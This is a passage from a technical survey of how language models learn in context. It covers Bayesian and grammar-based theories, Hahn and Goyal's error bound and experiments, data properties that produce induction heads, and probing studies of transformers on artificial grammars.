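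The proof requires text to come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which step between unseen states with fixed probabilities and produce a token at each step. The language model must reproduce the distribution of this text exactly. The marker between examples must not strongly favour one concept over another, and the concept behind the prompt must be among those in the training data.

To test the theory, they generated about 10 million tokens from five such concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) answered more accurately as the number and length of examples in the prompt increased. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept, when transitions between tokens were random, or when the prompt used concepts that were not in training. The failure with only one concept is good evidence that the mixture of concepts matters, at least in data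 this simple.

But the network with the lower loss did not always handle the prompts better. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM answered 96% of the longest prompts correctly and a 12-layer transformer answered 81%, although the LSTM had a slightly worse validation loss (1.35, compared with 1.33). Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs do well here because they resemble hidden Markov models.

Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, consider the hidden Markov assumption a possible oversimplification. They assume instead that documents do not contradict themselves and that a word keeps its meaning throughout a document. A model can then infer from examples that "foo" stands for a positive film review. Under some further conditions, they bound the average loss over T examples by

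−(1/T) log P(the association behind the examples)

This is the coin bound again, with a prior probability in place of 1/N. If "foo" has the required meaning in one document out of a thousand, learning this adds at most about 10 bits to the total loss over all the examples. The bound applies to a perfect language model and doesn't establish how closely a real one approaches it.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured this on artificial data. They compared small transformers with a Bayesian predictor that knows the family of possible sources but not which one produced the sequence. One transformer was trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with every bias from 0 to 1. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first transformer used 2.293 fewer bits than the second over 256 predictions. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by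 2.290 bits.

Some kinds of structure were much harder for transformers to learn. In one family, each token stood for a pair of symbols from two independent chains, and which token stood for which pair changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor was 0.038 bits per token worse than someone who knew the source. Two-layer transformers were about 0.14 bits worse, no better than a predictor that ignored the pairing. Eight-layer transformers with more training were only 0.04 bits worse.

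Feder and Urbanke also tested sources outside the training family by shuffling a source's labels, which had been fixed during training. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor and the transformer were both still about 2.3 bits per token worse than the ideal. The hidden Markov experiments showed a similar failure on unseen concepts. A network can predict very well within its training family and still be unable to learn a source outside it.

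Researchers dispute whether full-sized language models behave this way. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian learning requires when the order of the data does not matter. Under this property, a prediction should equal the average of the predictions one expects to make after the next observation. For example, after one coin toss that lands heads, the rule (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 3/4 and a tail would lower it to 1/2, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 2/3. A model that violates the property can still adapt to its context and save bits, but it is not doing exact Bayesian inference.

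### Which data produce the ability

The Bayesian account describes what an ideal predictor would do, but a network may also be able to lower its loss by storing answers. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times, so a network could instead look up the label earlier in the sequence.

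They then tested for each strategy separately. The model could label new characters with randomly assigned labels only by using the context. Familiar characters that did not appear in the context required in-weights learning, which means recalling stored associations between character and label. More bursty training data produced more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600, giving each class several possible labels, and using characters drawn by different people each had the same effect. The last result surprised the researchers, because variation makes the characters harder to recognise. The variation apparently hampered memorising the labels even more than it hampered looking them up in the context.

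In these experiments no network kept both abilities, although large language models have both. Chan and colleagues obtained both in one network by making some characters much more common than others. The network memorised the common characters and used context for the rest. This worked best when a character's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, also approximately describes word frequencies in many languages. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also treats burstiness and Zipf's law as properties that can speed up learning.

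These findings could reflect a preference for short rules, since a table of 1,600 labels takes longer to describe than one instruction to look in the context. They could also reflect the speed of learning. Once a network can look up most labels, its loss is low and it has little pressure to memorise them. In some runs, networks that began with in-context learning drifted back towards memorised labels, which counts against the idea that training settles on the shorter rule. The number of distinct sources matters in a similar way. On mixtures of topics, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds that transformers specialise in the training topics when there are few of them and learn in context when there are many.

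Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters failed Chan and colleagues' in-context test but succeeded on the hidden Markov and Wonka data. One difference is that their test used new character classes and reassigned labels, so passing it required more than predicting familiar kinds of sequence well.

Real text contains few lists of labelled examples, so a model has to learn to adapt to its context from looser patterns. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose that it learns from pairs of phrases that follow a similar template in the same stretch of text, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later, "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs automatically, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier phrases and checked whether it then predicted the end of a later phrase better.

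They replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the damaged text. For comparison, they damaged the same number of tokens chosen in other ways. They then tested the models on nine few-shot tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the input.

| Tokens replaced | Average relative drop in few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
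| Chosen at random | 1.5% |
| Ends of parallel phrases | 51.1% |
| Ends of parallel phrases, sparing repeated word pairs | 37.9% |
| Tokens that depend on distant context, sparing parallel phrases | 17.5% |

After fine-tuning on 128 examples, the models trained on text without parallel phrases did about as well as those trained on randomly damaged text, so they had not simply forgotten the tasks. The third row of the table is also evidence that in-context learning does not come from literal repetition alone. Even accuracy at copying fell by 82% when the damage spared the repeated word pairs, which suggests that models transfer what they learn from one kind of pattern to another.

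However, the experiment is better evidence of what maintains in-context learning than of how it first arises. Chen and colleagues did not train models from scratch, but started with GPT-2 models that could already learn in context. Their replacements put random tokens where a pattern in the context would have been useful. The models may have learned to rely less on such patterns, and the method was chosen partly so that they would unlearn them. The effect was also proportionally smaller in larger models. Average accuracy above chance fell from 17.3 to 5.1 points in the smallest model, but from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest, which had 1.6 billion parameters.

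### Predicting when induction heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did train from scratch, and they looked for induction heads directly. They found that the number of training updates before the heads appear is approximately

e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. For 512 sequences it gives only about 780 updates, but they contain 407 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986.

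The formula gives the timing for ordinary web text but does not explain why induction heads form. The heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and Aoyama and colleagues suspected that such short contexts contain too few repeated word pairs. They therefore generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled frequency, which is how often a token A returns after an earlier pair AB, and reliability, which is how often B then follows again.

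Across 60 small models, the heads formed only above a boundary in frequency and reliability, and reliability mattered more than twice as much. The heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the two values swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. Feder and Urbanke found a related pattern in their transformers. Using the order of the tokens saved 0.263 bits when tokens had strongly preferred successors, almost exactly the Bayesian predictor's 0.262, but brought no gain when each token was independent of the one before.

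Code length helps explain why it matters so much how reliably B follows A. Suppose that without copying, a model would give B a probability of 0.01. If B follows A 90% of the time, knowing this saves about 5.5 bits on average each time A returns. If B follows 10% of the time, it saves only 0.2 bits. Even if A returns nine times as often in the less reliable text, the saving there is only about a third as much in total.

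### Useful repetition or short rules

Code length here is just another measure of how much repetition helps prediction. Using it does not require the claim that training prefers rules with short descriptions. The coin argument and the theories of Riechers and Xie do not require that claim either, because they compare predictors only by their loss.

Useful repetition is also not always enough for induction heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences in which the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before, then added many reliable repetitions. With 10,000 equally common tokens and a reliability of 0.9, copying would save more than 11 bits each time it applied. Over the billion tokens of a training run, it would save billions of bits, far more than it could plausibly take to describe two attention heads. Yet the main measure, which checks where heads direct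 their attention, detected no induction heads. Other measures showed partial copying in some of these models, so the failure may not have been complete. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that when the next token does not depend on the current one, a model may never learn to use earlier tokens for its predictions.

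## A proof that compositional text makes in-context learning possible

Large language models can learn from a prompt that labels volleyball an animal and onions a sport, although probably no training document uses those labels, so recognising a training source cannot explain all in-context learning. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, trace this flexibility to the compositional structure of text. Writers build text from operations, such as naming a country's capital or listing several things of the same kind, which they apply to new objects and in new combinations. A good predictor of such text has to allow for new combinations. Hahn and Goyal prove that an ideal predictor makes only a limited number of errors on any task that the grammar that generated its training text can express. The limit is lower for tasks with shorter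 descriptions.

### The grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that generate nested structure, each replacing one symbol regardless of the symbols around it. One rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase", and another might replace "noun phrase" with "the cat". The replacements form a derivation tree, and the words at the ends of its branches make up the sentence. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each rule has a probability, and the probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it.

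Hahn and Goyal define a compositional attribute grammar, in which a probabilistic context-free grammar generates derivation trees and a "yield operation" turns each tree into text. The yield operation can pass attributes between parts of the tree. In "Indonesia, particularly Jakarta, its capital", two parts share the attribute Indonesia, and the yield operation supplies Jakarta because it is that country's capital. The operation must therefore contain facts about the world as well as rules of language. It can also repeat part of a tree with a different object each time, as in a list of countries with their capitals.

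The world behind the text is a finite set of named objects. A task is a function from an object to one or more objects, such as from a country to its capital. The grammar can express a task if it has a tree that produces the right answer for every input.

In this theory, the description length D of a tree is the number of its nodes. Hahn and Goyal's tree for "capital of" has two. If the rarest rule in the grammar has probability p_min, then

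P(tree) ≥ 2^(−ρD), where ρ = −log2 p_min

so it takes at most ρ bits per node to state a tree. With a rarest rule of probability 1/8, for example, that is 3 bits per node, and a tree with two nodes has a probability of at least 1/64.

### The cost of repetition

A few-shot prompt applies one operation to several objects in a row, so the argument depends on how easily the grammar can produce that kind of repetition. Hahn and Goyal measure this by the iteration complexity R_n, which is roughly the number of extra nodes it takes to apply an operation to n objects instead of one. More exactly, R_n is the smallest number for which every operation, with every choice of n different objects, has a repeating tree that satisfies

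D(repeating tree) ≤ R_n + D(operation) + (1/ρ) log2(p × N)

Here N is the number of ways to choose the objects, and p is the probability that the repeating tree produces this particular choice. When all choices are equally likely, p × N = 1 and the last term disappears.

If the grammar has a rule that means "do this for each of several objects", one extra node is enough, and R_n = 1. Long lists are usually rarer than short ones, which increases R_n. If the probability of a list with n items falls as a power of n, R_n grows at most in proportion to log n, so this upper limit rises by the same amount from 10 items to 100 as from 100 to 1,000.

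An ordinary context-free grammar has no general rule of this kind. It could have a rule for one task, such as "write a country and its capital, then apply this rule again", and an ideal predictor trained on its text could then continue a list of capitals. But every other task would need its own rule, because the grammar expands each branch of the tree independently and has no general way to make one branch repeat the pattern of another.

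The limit comes from the classic result that no context-free grammar generates exactly the strings made of a sequence followed by an identical copy of it. Suppose every input in a prompt has the same answer, an arbitrary string of words. The predictor only has to copy that string from the earlier examples, which is the kind of thing induction heads do. Hahn and Goyal argue that, for any fixed context-free grammar, the ideal predictor must fail at this copying task once the string is long enough.

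A context-free tree that repeats an operation n times needs about n × D(operation) nodes. R_n has to be a single number that works for operations of every size, so it is infinite for a context-free grammar whenever n is greater than 1.

Linguists have argued since at least the 1980s that context-free grammars are too restrictive for natural language, partly because of repetition. In "Paris is the capital of France, Rome of Italy and Madrid of Spain", the writer states the relation once and applies it three times. Linguists call this gapping, and grammars slightly more powerful than context-free ones can describe it. Hahn and Goyal show that any minimalist grammar, a popular type of these more powerful grammars, can be extended so that repeating a function takes a single node, provided that the function contains no repetition itself. This makes it plausible that human languages can express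 repetition with few nodes, but it does not measure R_n for English.

### The bound on errors

The theorem concerns a predictor that knows exactly how often every string would occur in an endless supply of documents from the grammar. Given a prompt, it computes

p(next token | prompt) = expected count of the prompt followed by that token / expected count of the prompt

Take a series of n prompts for the same task. The first contains only an input, and each later one adds a solved example, as in "France Paris; Italy Rome; Japan". Theorem 1 states that, on average over random choices of the inputs,

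total errors on the n prompts = O(R_n + D(task))

The constants hidden in the O(…) depend on the grammar, the separator between examples and the average document length, but not on the task, the number of objects or the number of examples. If R_n = 1, the total number of errors has a fixed limit however long the series is, so the error rate must fall towards zero. It also falls towards zero if R_n grows more slowly than n.

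Suppose the world has about 1,000 objects, so that a randomly chosen name takes 10 bits. The text "France Paris; Italy Rome; Japan Tokyo" could come from a document that strings together random names, in which case each country and capital takes 10 bits. It could also come from a document that lists countries with their capitals. Then the capitals take no bits, because they follow from the countries, but the tree needs extra nodes for the repetition and the relation. If those nodes take 20 bits, the two explanations are equally long after two pairs. After three pairs, the list explanation is 10 bits shorter, which makes it about 1,000 times as likely, and the predictor will confidently follow "Peru" with "Lima".

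Other structured explanations also compete. A document might alternate between naming capitals and naming largest cities, but that takes a larger tree, so it starts out less likely. A plain list of largest cities takes a tree about the same size as a list of capitals and fits France, Italy and Japan equally well. If the predictor favours that explanation, it will predict "Sydney" for Australia. Adding "Canberra" to the prompt then rules it out, so the error helps narrow down the task.

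The general proof does the same accounting. A tree for one example, with its input, answer and separator, needs at most D(task) + 3 nodes, and repeating it n times adds R_n. The ideal predictor gives the whole series of examples at least the probability that the grammar gives it through this tree, which puts an upper limit on the code length of the series. Part of that code length goes on the inputs, which no predictor could anticipate because they are random. What is left for the answers is at most

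ρ × (R_n + D(task) + 3) + constants

bits. Whenever the predictor's first choice is wrong, the right answer had a probability of at most 1/2, so encoding it took at least 1 bit. There can therefore be no more errors than there are bits.

As in the earlier argument about identifying a coin, the number of bits depends on how likely the right explanation was at the start. But Xie and colleagues assumed a fixed list of sources, whereas a grammar gives some probability to an unlimited number of combinations. Riechers and colleagues made the point that performance on one task depends on the others in training. The theorem makes this more specific, since a new task is easy when the grammar can build it from few parts.

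The bound also holds when misleading text is added. Hahn and Goyal consider a second kind of document that looks just like a list of examples but ends with a random answer. The predictor makes more errors, but their total still grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, because each misleading document contains many correct pairs before the wrong one. By contrast, with a context-free grammar that has a special rule for one task, adding rules that produce such documents can prevent in-context learning altogether.

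### Writing out the steps

In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples show intermediate steps before the answer. A direct prompt might read "Mozart Vienna", while a chain-of-thought prompt would read "Mozart Austria Vienna". For the direct version, Theorem 1's bound depends on the description length of the whole composed function. Theorem 2 bounds the errors on each written step by O(R_n + D(function for that step)). The proof treats the other step as random filler, so the bound holds on average over all possible functions for that step, and the errors for a particular pair of functions could exceed it.

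The theorem does not help if the examples give the step after the answer, as an explanation, because the predictor must still produce the composed answer first. Hahn and Goyal point to earlier experiments in which large language models also gained much more from steps before the answer than from explanations after it.

The predicted advantage is modest, though. In the worst case, the two steps fail on different inputs and their errors add up, so writing out the intermediate step is no better than predicting the answer directly. More realistically, both steps fail on short prompts and succeed on longer ones, so the total number of errors is about that of the harder step. The tree for the composed function is at most about as big as the two separate trees together, so if the two functions are equally complex, writing out the step should prevent at most about half of the ideal predictor's errors.

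### Experiments in a world of 30 objects

To see whether trained transformers behave like the ideal predictor, Hahn and Goyal built an artificial world of 30 objects and 10 functions that map objects to objects. They chose the functions at random, except for one that returned its input unchanged. They trained models similar to GPT-2, with 14, 21, 42 and 85 million parameters, on 500 million tokens of text about this world. They trained on 64 tokens at a time and made up to 20 passes over the data.

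The researchers made four versions of the training text. For the compositional version, they generated short random programs and used the output of each as a document. A program might loop through ten random objects, look up f(x) for each object x, and print both. Programs could also introduce new objects by their relation to earlier ones and use if-then-else conditions.

| Training text | What a document contains | Results for the 85-million-parameter model |
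|---|---|---|
| Function prompts | Every object, each followed by its value under one function | Solved function evaluation only |
| Five hidden Markov models | Output from a mixture of five fixed processes | Solved none of the tasks |
| A new hidden Markov model per document | Output from a process made for that document | Above chance on tasks that combine known relations, but not on classification or composition |
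| Compositional | Output of a random short program | Nearly perfect on the simplest tasks and above chance on every group |

In function evaluation, the model saw pairs of x and f(x) and had to complete a new pair. Harder tasks combined several relations. In the "missing link" task, the model received two objects and had to name the object that connected them through two functions. In a classification task, it had to tell which of two functions linked a pair. The prompts contained 2 to 14 examples. Nothing marked which tokens were inputs, answers or separators, and the separator was itself one of the 30 objects.

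The five-process data closely followed the design of Xie and colleagues, who had obtained in-context learning from it on prompts that used the training concepts. Its failure here suggests that the ability they found was fairly narrow. The function prompts had plenty of repetition and used the same format as the test, but they prepared the model for only one kind of task.

In the compositional version, the results mostly followed the theory. Hahn and Goyal measured a task's complexity by the number of elementary statements, such as f(x) = z, in its definition. More complex tasks tended to need longer prompts. Accuracy fell when they enlarged the grammar by increasing the number of functions from 10 to 20 or 30. The theory predicts that adding objects does no harm, and with 300 objects instead of 30, accuracy on tasks that combine known relations rose. It was then almost perfect even on tasks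 with eight elementary statements.

With 30 objects, tasks with many statements remained hard. Classification did too, and even the largest model did only somewhat better than chance on it. Larger models outperformed small ones most on complex tasks, since the small ones already did well on simple tasks. Many abilities appeared suddenly during training, while the loss on the training text fell smoothly.

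Hahn and Goyal also made sure that no training program used two particular functions together. The models were nearly as accurate on tasks that combined these two as on tasks that combined other pairs, and accuracy dropped significantly only on some of the tasks with eight statements. This is good evidence that small models can learn to combine pieces of knowledge that never appeared together in a training document. Such evidence would be hard to get from a large language model, because nobody can easily rule out that its training data already combined them.

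Even the largest model failed to compose the two separated functions in one step. When the examples included the intermediate object before the answer, even the smallest model succeeded. Putting the object after the answer helped only the larger models. The order of these results agrees with Theorem 2, but going from failure to success is a much bigger effect than halving the errors. An ideal predictor has unlimited computing power, but a transformer has to compute its answer in a fixed number of layers. Writing out the intermediate object gives the transformer another pass through those layers. The theorem leaves out this extra computation, which may explain a large part of the benefit.

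Hahn and Goyal tested whether the results depended on documents that the random programs happened to produce in the same format as the test prompts. They removed every document that contained a valid prompt of at least four examples for any test task, then retrained the 21-million-parameter model. The removed documents made up less than 0.02% of the total, and the pattern of accuracy across tasks hardly changed.

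They also removed features of the programs one at a time. In-context learning disappeared when they removed either loops or the way to introduce related objects. Removing the if-then-else conditions did no noticeable harm, even on tasks whose definitions contain an "or". The effect of removing loops supports the theory's emphasis on repetition, but the function prompts show that repetition alone gives only a narrow ability. In these experiments, the models needed both repetition and varied combinations of operations.

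In the 21-million-parameter model, some attention heads in the top layer attended to tokens that the same line of the program had produced earlier in the document. When Hahn and Goyal restricted the top-layer heads to such positions, the model's predictions improved. The same restriction in lower layers made predictions worse. An induction head matches an earlier occurrence of the same token, whereas these heads found an earlier token with the same role. Hahn and Goyal suggest that the two kinds of head may be related.

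They also tested text-davinci-003, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, on operations on random ten-letter strings, such as reversing a string or swapping its first and last letters. Accuracy again rose with the number of examples, and rose earlier for simpler tasks. Combining operations was difficult, and intermediate steps helped more when they came before the answer than after it. Classification was easier than it had been for the small models. The strings were almost certainly new to the model, but the operations are common in computer code, so this test is weaker evidence about new tasks than the experiments with separated functions.

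### From the ideal predictor to a trained network

The proof assumes an ideal predictor that has exact probabilities even for prompts that appear in no training document. This skips the hardest part of explaining how a real network learns in context, because the training loss does not determine what the network predicts on such prompts, as in the Wonka experiment. Hahn and Goyal leave finite models and finite data to future work. Their experiments show that small transformers can come close to the ideal predictor in one artificial world, but the theorem does not explain why.

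The grammar generates short trees more often, so a predictor that matches the text favours short explanations. Hahn and Goyal call this an implicit bias like that of the minimum description length principle. If the grammar could run any computer program, D would correspond to Kolmogorov complexity and the predictor to Solomonoff induction. But D counts nodes in the tree behind a document, not parameters in a network. The theorem, like the training loss, puts no penalty on a network's size, so it doesn't show that training favours simple networks.

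The hidden constants can also make the bound useless for prompts of ordinary length. Suppose the rarest rule in the grammar has a probability of 1/1,000, so that ρ is about 10 bits. With R_n = 1 and two nodes for "capital of", the main term is 10 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 60 bits. An average document length of 1,000 tokens adds about 10 more bits. Even without the remaining constants, the theorem allows about 70 errors, which is no restriction on a prompt with ten examples. Because ρ depends on the rarest rule in the grammar, a single rare rule weakens the bound for every task.

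Hahn and Goyal acknowledge that the bound may be uninformative when there are few objects, because the inputs must all be different, which limits the number of examples in a prompt. They add that it always becomes informative if the number of objects grows without limit while the grammar stays the same. This is mathematically correct, but people usually give a model only a handful of examples, and models often succeed with those. The theorem's prediction that complex tasks need more examples is more useful than its bound on the number of errors.

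The artificial documents differ from real text in a way that probably makes in-context learning easier. Each random program has its own structure, which repeats throughout one document and never appears again. English documents share vocabulary and grammar, so a model can save many bits by storing these in its weights. A model trained on the artificial text gains far more from working out the structure from context than one trained on English. For real text, the best support is indirect and comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments on parallel phrases.

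The theorem also covers only functions on a fixed set of objects, whereas people ask language models to judge the sentiment of a sentence or answer a question about a passage. Hahn and Goyal haven't extended their bound to such open-ended inputs. Counting the nodes in "is this review positive?" would require a grammar for the text that contains it.

### Three explanations tested on LLaMA2

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tried to test the idea of composition on the language model LLaMA2, using ordinary text classification tasks. They compared three explanations of few-shot learning:

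- In task selection, the model recognises a task that it saw in training.
- In meta-learning, training has given the model a general learning algorithm, such as a form of regression, which it applies to the examples.
- In structured task selection, the model combines tasks from training into a new one. Li and colleagues credit Hahn and Goyal with the theoretical groundwork for this explanation.

To test task selection, they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, such as "tang" for every positive review. The model had almost certainly never seen such a task. With few examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 did little better than chance, but its score rose above 80% with more examples. On two of the three datasets, it matched its score with the normal labels. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of task selection, in which the model can only look up tasks it has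 seen before.

To test meta-learning, they kept the normal labels and applied a fixed transformation to the text of the reviews and news items. The transformed text could still be classified in principle. A simple logistic regression on token counts, trained on the same examples, scored about 50%, compared with 41% for random guessing. LLaMA2 stayed at or below chance, even when the examples filled its context window.

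Li and colleagues conclude that the model does not learn new tasks with a general algorithm, but the experiment only counts against an algorithm that works equally well on any input. A model could instead apply a learning algorithm to features it already extracts from text, such as whether a review sounds favourable. It would then handle new labels but fail on scrambled reviews, as LLaMA2 did. The regression was also only nine points better than guessing, so the scrambled task was hard for any learner with so few examples.

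In another test, Li and colleagues removed the reviews and kept only the relabelling. The prompt listed 32 pairs of an original label and its arbitrary token, then repeated one of the labels, so the model only had to look up the answer in the prompt. A linear regression solved this almost perfectly. LLaMA2 scored about 93% on the datasets with few classes but only 59.8% on DBpedia, which has many more, and its scores on that dataset were unrelated to the regression's. Li and colleagues see this as evidence against the claim that induction heads copy any pattern. The result does show that a large model's copying depends on what it has to copy, though other parts of the model might have overridden heads that copied correctly.

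If the model handles a relabelled task by composing two steps, first judging the review and then translating the label, it should do better with label translations that it performs well on their own. Across 500 random translations per dataset, the correlation between its scores on the relabelled task and on the translation alone was 0.34 to 0.42. The effect is reliable but accounts for only 12% to 18% of the variation.

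The model also learned meaningful translations more easily than random ones. On DBpedia it scored 95.8% when synonyms replaced the labels, 84.5% when antonyms did, and 59.8% when random tokens did. To explain why it could learn random-looking translations at all, Li and colleagues chained synonyms together. "Adamant" can lead to "firm" and "firm" to "company", so a few familiar steps connect two words that seem unrelated. LLaMA2 learned translations built from such chains, but its scores fell as the chains got longer.

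These results are consistent with composition but don't establish it. A model that associates words more easily when their meanings are related would also do best on synonyms and get worse as the chains led to less closely related words. The researchers did not look inside LLaMA2 to see whether it computed the intermediate words. They also note that they tested only one family of models, and call their formal definitions "a bit more vibes-based than we would have liked". They define composition as a simple chain of tasks, without a grammar or repetition, so the experiments do not test D or R_n.

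### Tasks with no probability in training

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) take a different view of new combinations in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. They assume that training gives a model a finite set of tasks, as Xie and colleagues did, and that any task outside this set has a prior probability of exactly zero. No number of examples can then make the model select such a task as a whole, but the model can still carry it out in steps if each step is a task it knows. The errors of the steps add up, so one badly learned step can spoil the result.

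In Hahn and Goyal's grammar, a new combination has a small but nonzero probability, so enough examples can always identify it directly. Their experiments give some support to each view. Without writing out any steps, the models solved many tasks that combined the two separated functions. But when they had to apply one function to the output of the other, they succeeded only if the prompt included the intermediate object.

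The newer theory also covers instructions that training never paired with the task. For example, a speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", when the word appeared in the model's training data mainly in code, where it means "undo". A single odd instruction misleads the model by a fixed amount, while every example adds evidence about the intended task, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If every example comes with its own odd instruction, the misleading effect can grow as fast as the evidence.

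This guarantee again applies to an idealised predictor. For a real model, Tong and colleagues add a separate error term, which they can keep small only under further assumptions. They also take the division into steps as given, so their theory does not explain how a model would find the right steps.

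## How trained models infer grammar from context

Hahn and Goyal's ideal predictor starts with the grammar behind its training text and uses the prompt only to find the right structure within that grammar. A trained network can either store a grammar in its weights during training or infer an unfamiliar one from the strings in its prompt. Only the second is in-context learning, but the most detailed evidence about deeply nested grammars concerns those stored in the weights.

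### One grammar stored in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2, each on text from a single artificial context-free grammar. In their hardest grammars, one top symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of which expands again, until only tokens remain after six rounds. A string can be up to 729 tokens long but uses only three different tokens, so a short stretch could have come from many different symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that a person might need half an hour and scratch paper to check whether a string follows the rules.

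The textbook method for this check is dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers. It finds which symbols could have produced each short stretch of the string, then combines the results for neighbouring stretches to cover longer ones.

The networks learned these grammars well from next-token prediction alone. On the hardest grammar, the best network's loss was less than 0.001 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knows the rules. The network could not have done this by memorising strings, because the language probably contains more than 10^80 of them.

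Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's activations, to predict the hidden symbols above each token. These symbols did not appear in the training text. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent on the hardest grammar.

| Network | Level nearest the tokens | Next level up | Middle level | Next level up | Level nearest the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
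| Original GPT-2 design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| With rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| With fixed, uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked at attention, after subtracting each head's general preference for certain distances. Tokens at the end of a phrase (a phrase being all the tokens that come from one hidden symbol) attended most strongly to the ends of the nearest neighbouring phrases. A dynamic program would need to retrieve its earlier results from exactly these positions, so they conclude that the networks use a similar algorithm.

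The third row of the table makes this less certain. That variant replaced learned attention with plain averages over past tokens, so the network could not attend selectively to the ends of phrases. The probes still recovered the hidden symbols about as well as in the other versions, and the network predicted better than the original GPT-2 design. Learned attention gave the lowest loss, but most of the performance did not depend on it. The probes show that the networks hold the information a dynamic program would need, but not how they compute it.

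More recent work has not settled this. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) accepts that transformers approximate a standard dynamic program for such grammars, but says earlier studies do not explain how transformers learn it in training or how much data they need. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly learn to recognise hand-picked context-free languages.

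In all these experiments, the network needs to model only the grammar it was trained on. It can still perform poorly when a prompt contains errors, as Allen-Zhu and Li's networks did unless some of their training text also contained errors.

### New regular languages in the prompt

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues tested the second ability in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) by giving networks a different language in every sequence. They used regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can generate by emitting a symbol each time it moves between states. Each machine was random, with 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols. Each sequence contained 10 to 20 strings from one machine, about 380 symbols in all. The test used new machines, so a network could predict their strings only by learning from the sequence itself.

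Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures, trained on 150 to 40,000 sequences. Transformers did much better than the rest. Unless they had a lot of training data, most of the others did worse than a method that predicts the next symbol by counting which symbols had followed the last few. On an easier task, where the network only had to look up the value paired with a key, nine of the ten architectures succeeded with 5,000 training examples. This may be why recurrent networks kept up with transformers on the Wonka documents, which only required telling two names apart. No single-layer network learned the regular languages.

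The researchers then examined an eight-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token, so together they gave every position a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 used this record to find where the last two tokens had occurred earlier in the same order, and attended to the token that came next. For instance, when the text ended in "nh", it attended to every symbol that had followed "nh" before. This is an induction head that matches two tokens instead of one, and Akyürek and colleagues call it an n-gram head.

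A network that had reconstructed the machine could do better than this by pooling what it had seen after different strings that lead to the same state. The heads did not pick out positions that shared a state. However, the network did hold some of this information, since probes could detect shared states in its activations, and did so better in transformers than in other architectures.

The network's predictions also resembled those of models that count. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. Over the first 100 symbols, a 12-layer transformer was on average 0.21 from a model that counts what followed the last two tokens and 0.31 from the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method that tries to recover the hidden machine. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network that received only the frequencies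 after the last two tokens, after the last token and overall, and had learned how to weight them. Two transformers trained from different random weights were 0.11 apart.

The transformer's predictions were 0.36 from the true probabilities, but some of that error is unavoidable so early in a sequence. Nobody knows how much, because computing the best possible predictions for this task would take too much computation. The comparison therefore shows that the transformer resembles a good counting method, but it doesn't show how much better a predictor that inferred the machine would be.

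The researchers tested whether the heads are useful by building them into two other architectures, RetNet and GLA, which replace ordinary attention with running summaries that need less computation. The added heads always attended to exact matches, a rule that was fixed rather than learned.

| Model | Predictions the machine allows | Distance from the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | 0.203 |
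| RetNet | 80.0% | 0.392 |
| RetNet, matching one token | 81.4% | 0.310 |
| RetNet, matching one and two tokens | 92.5% | 0.229 |
| RetNet, matching one, two and three tokens | 94.0% | 0.217 |
| GLA | 52.6% | 0.624 |
| GLA, matching one token | 81.9% | 0.302 |
| GLA, matching one and two tokens | 92.9% | 0.211 |
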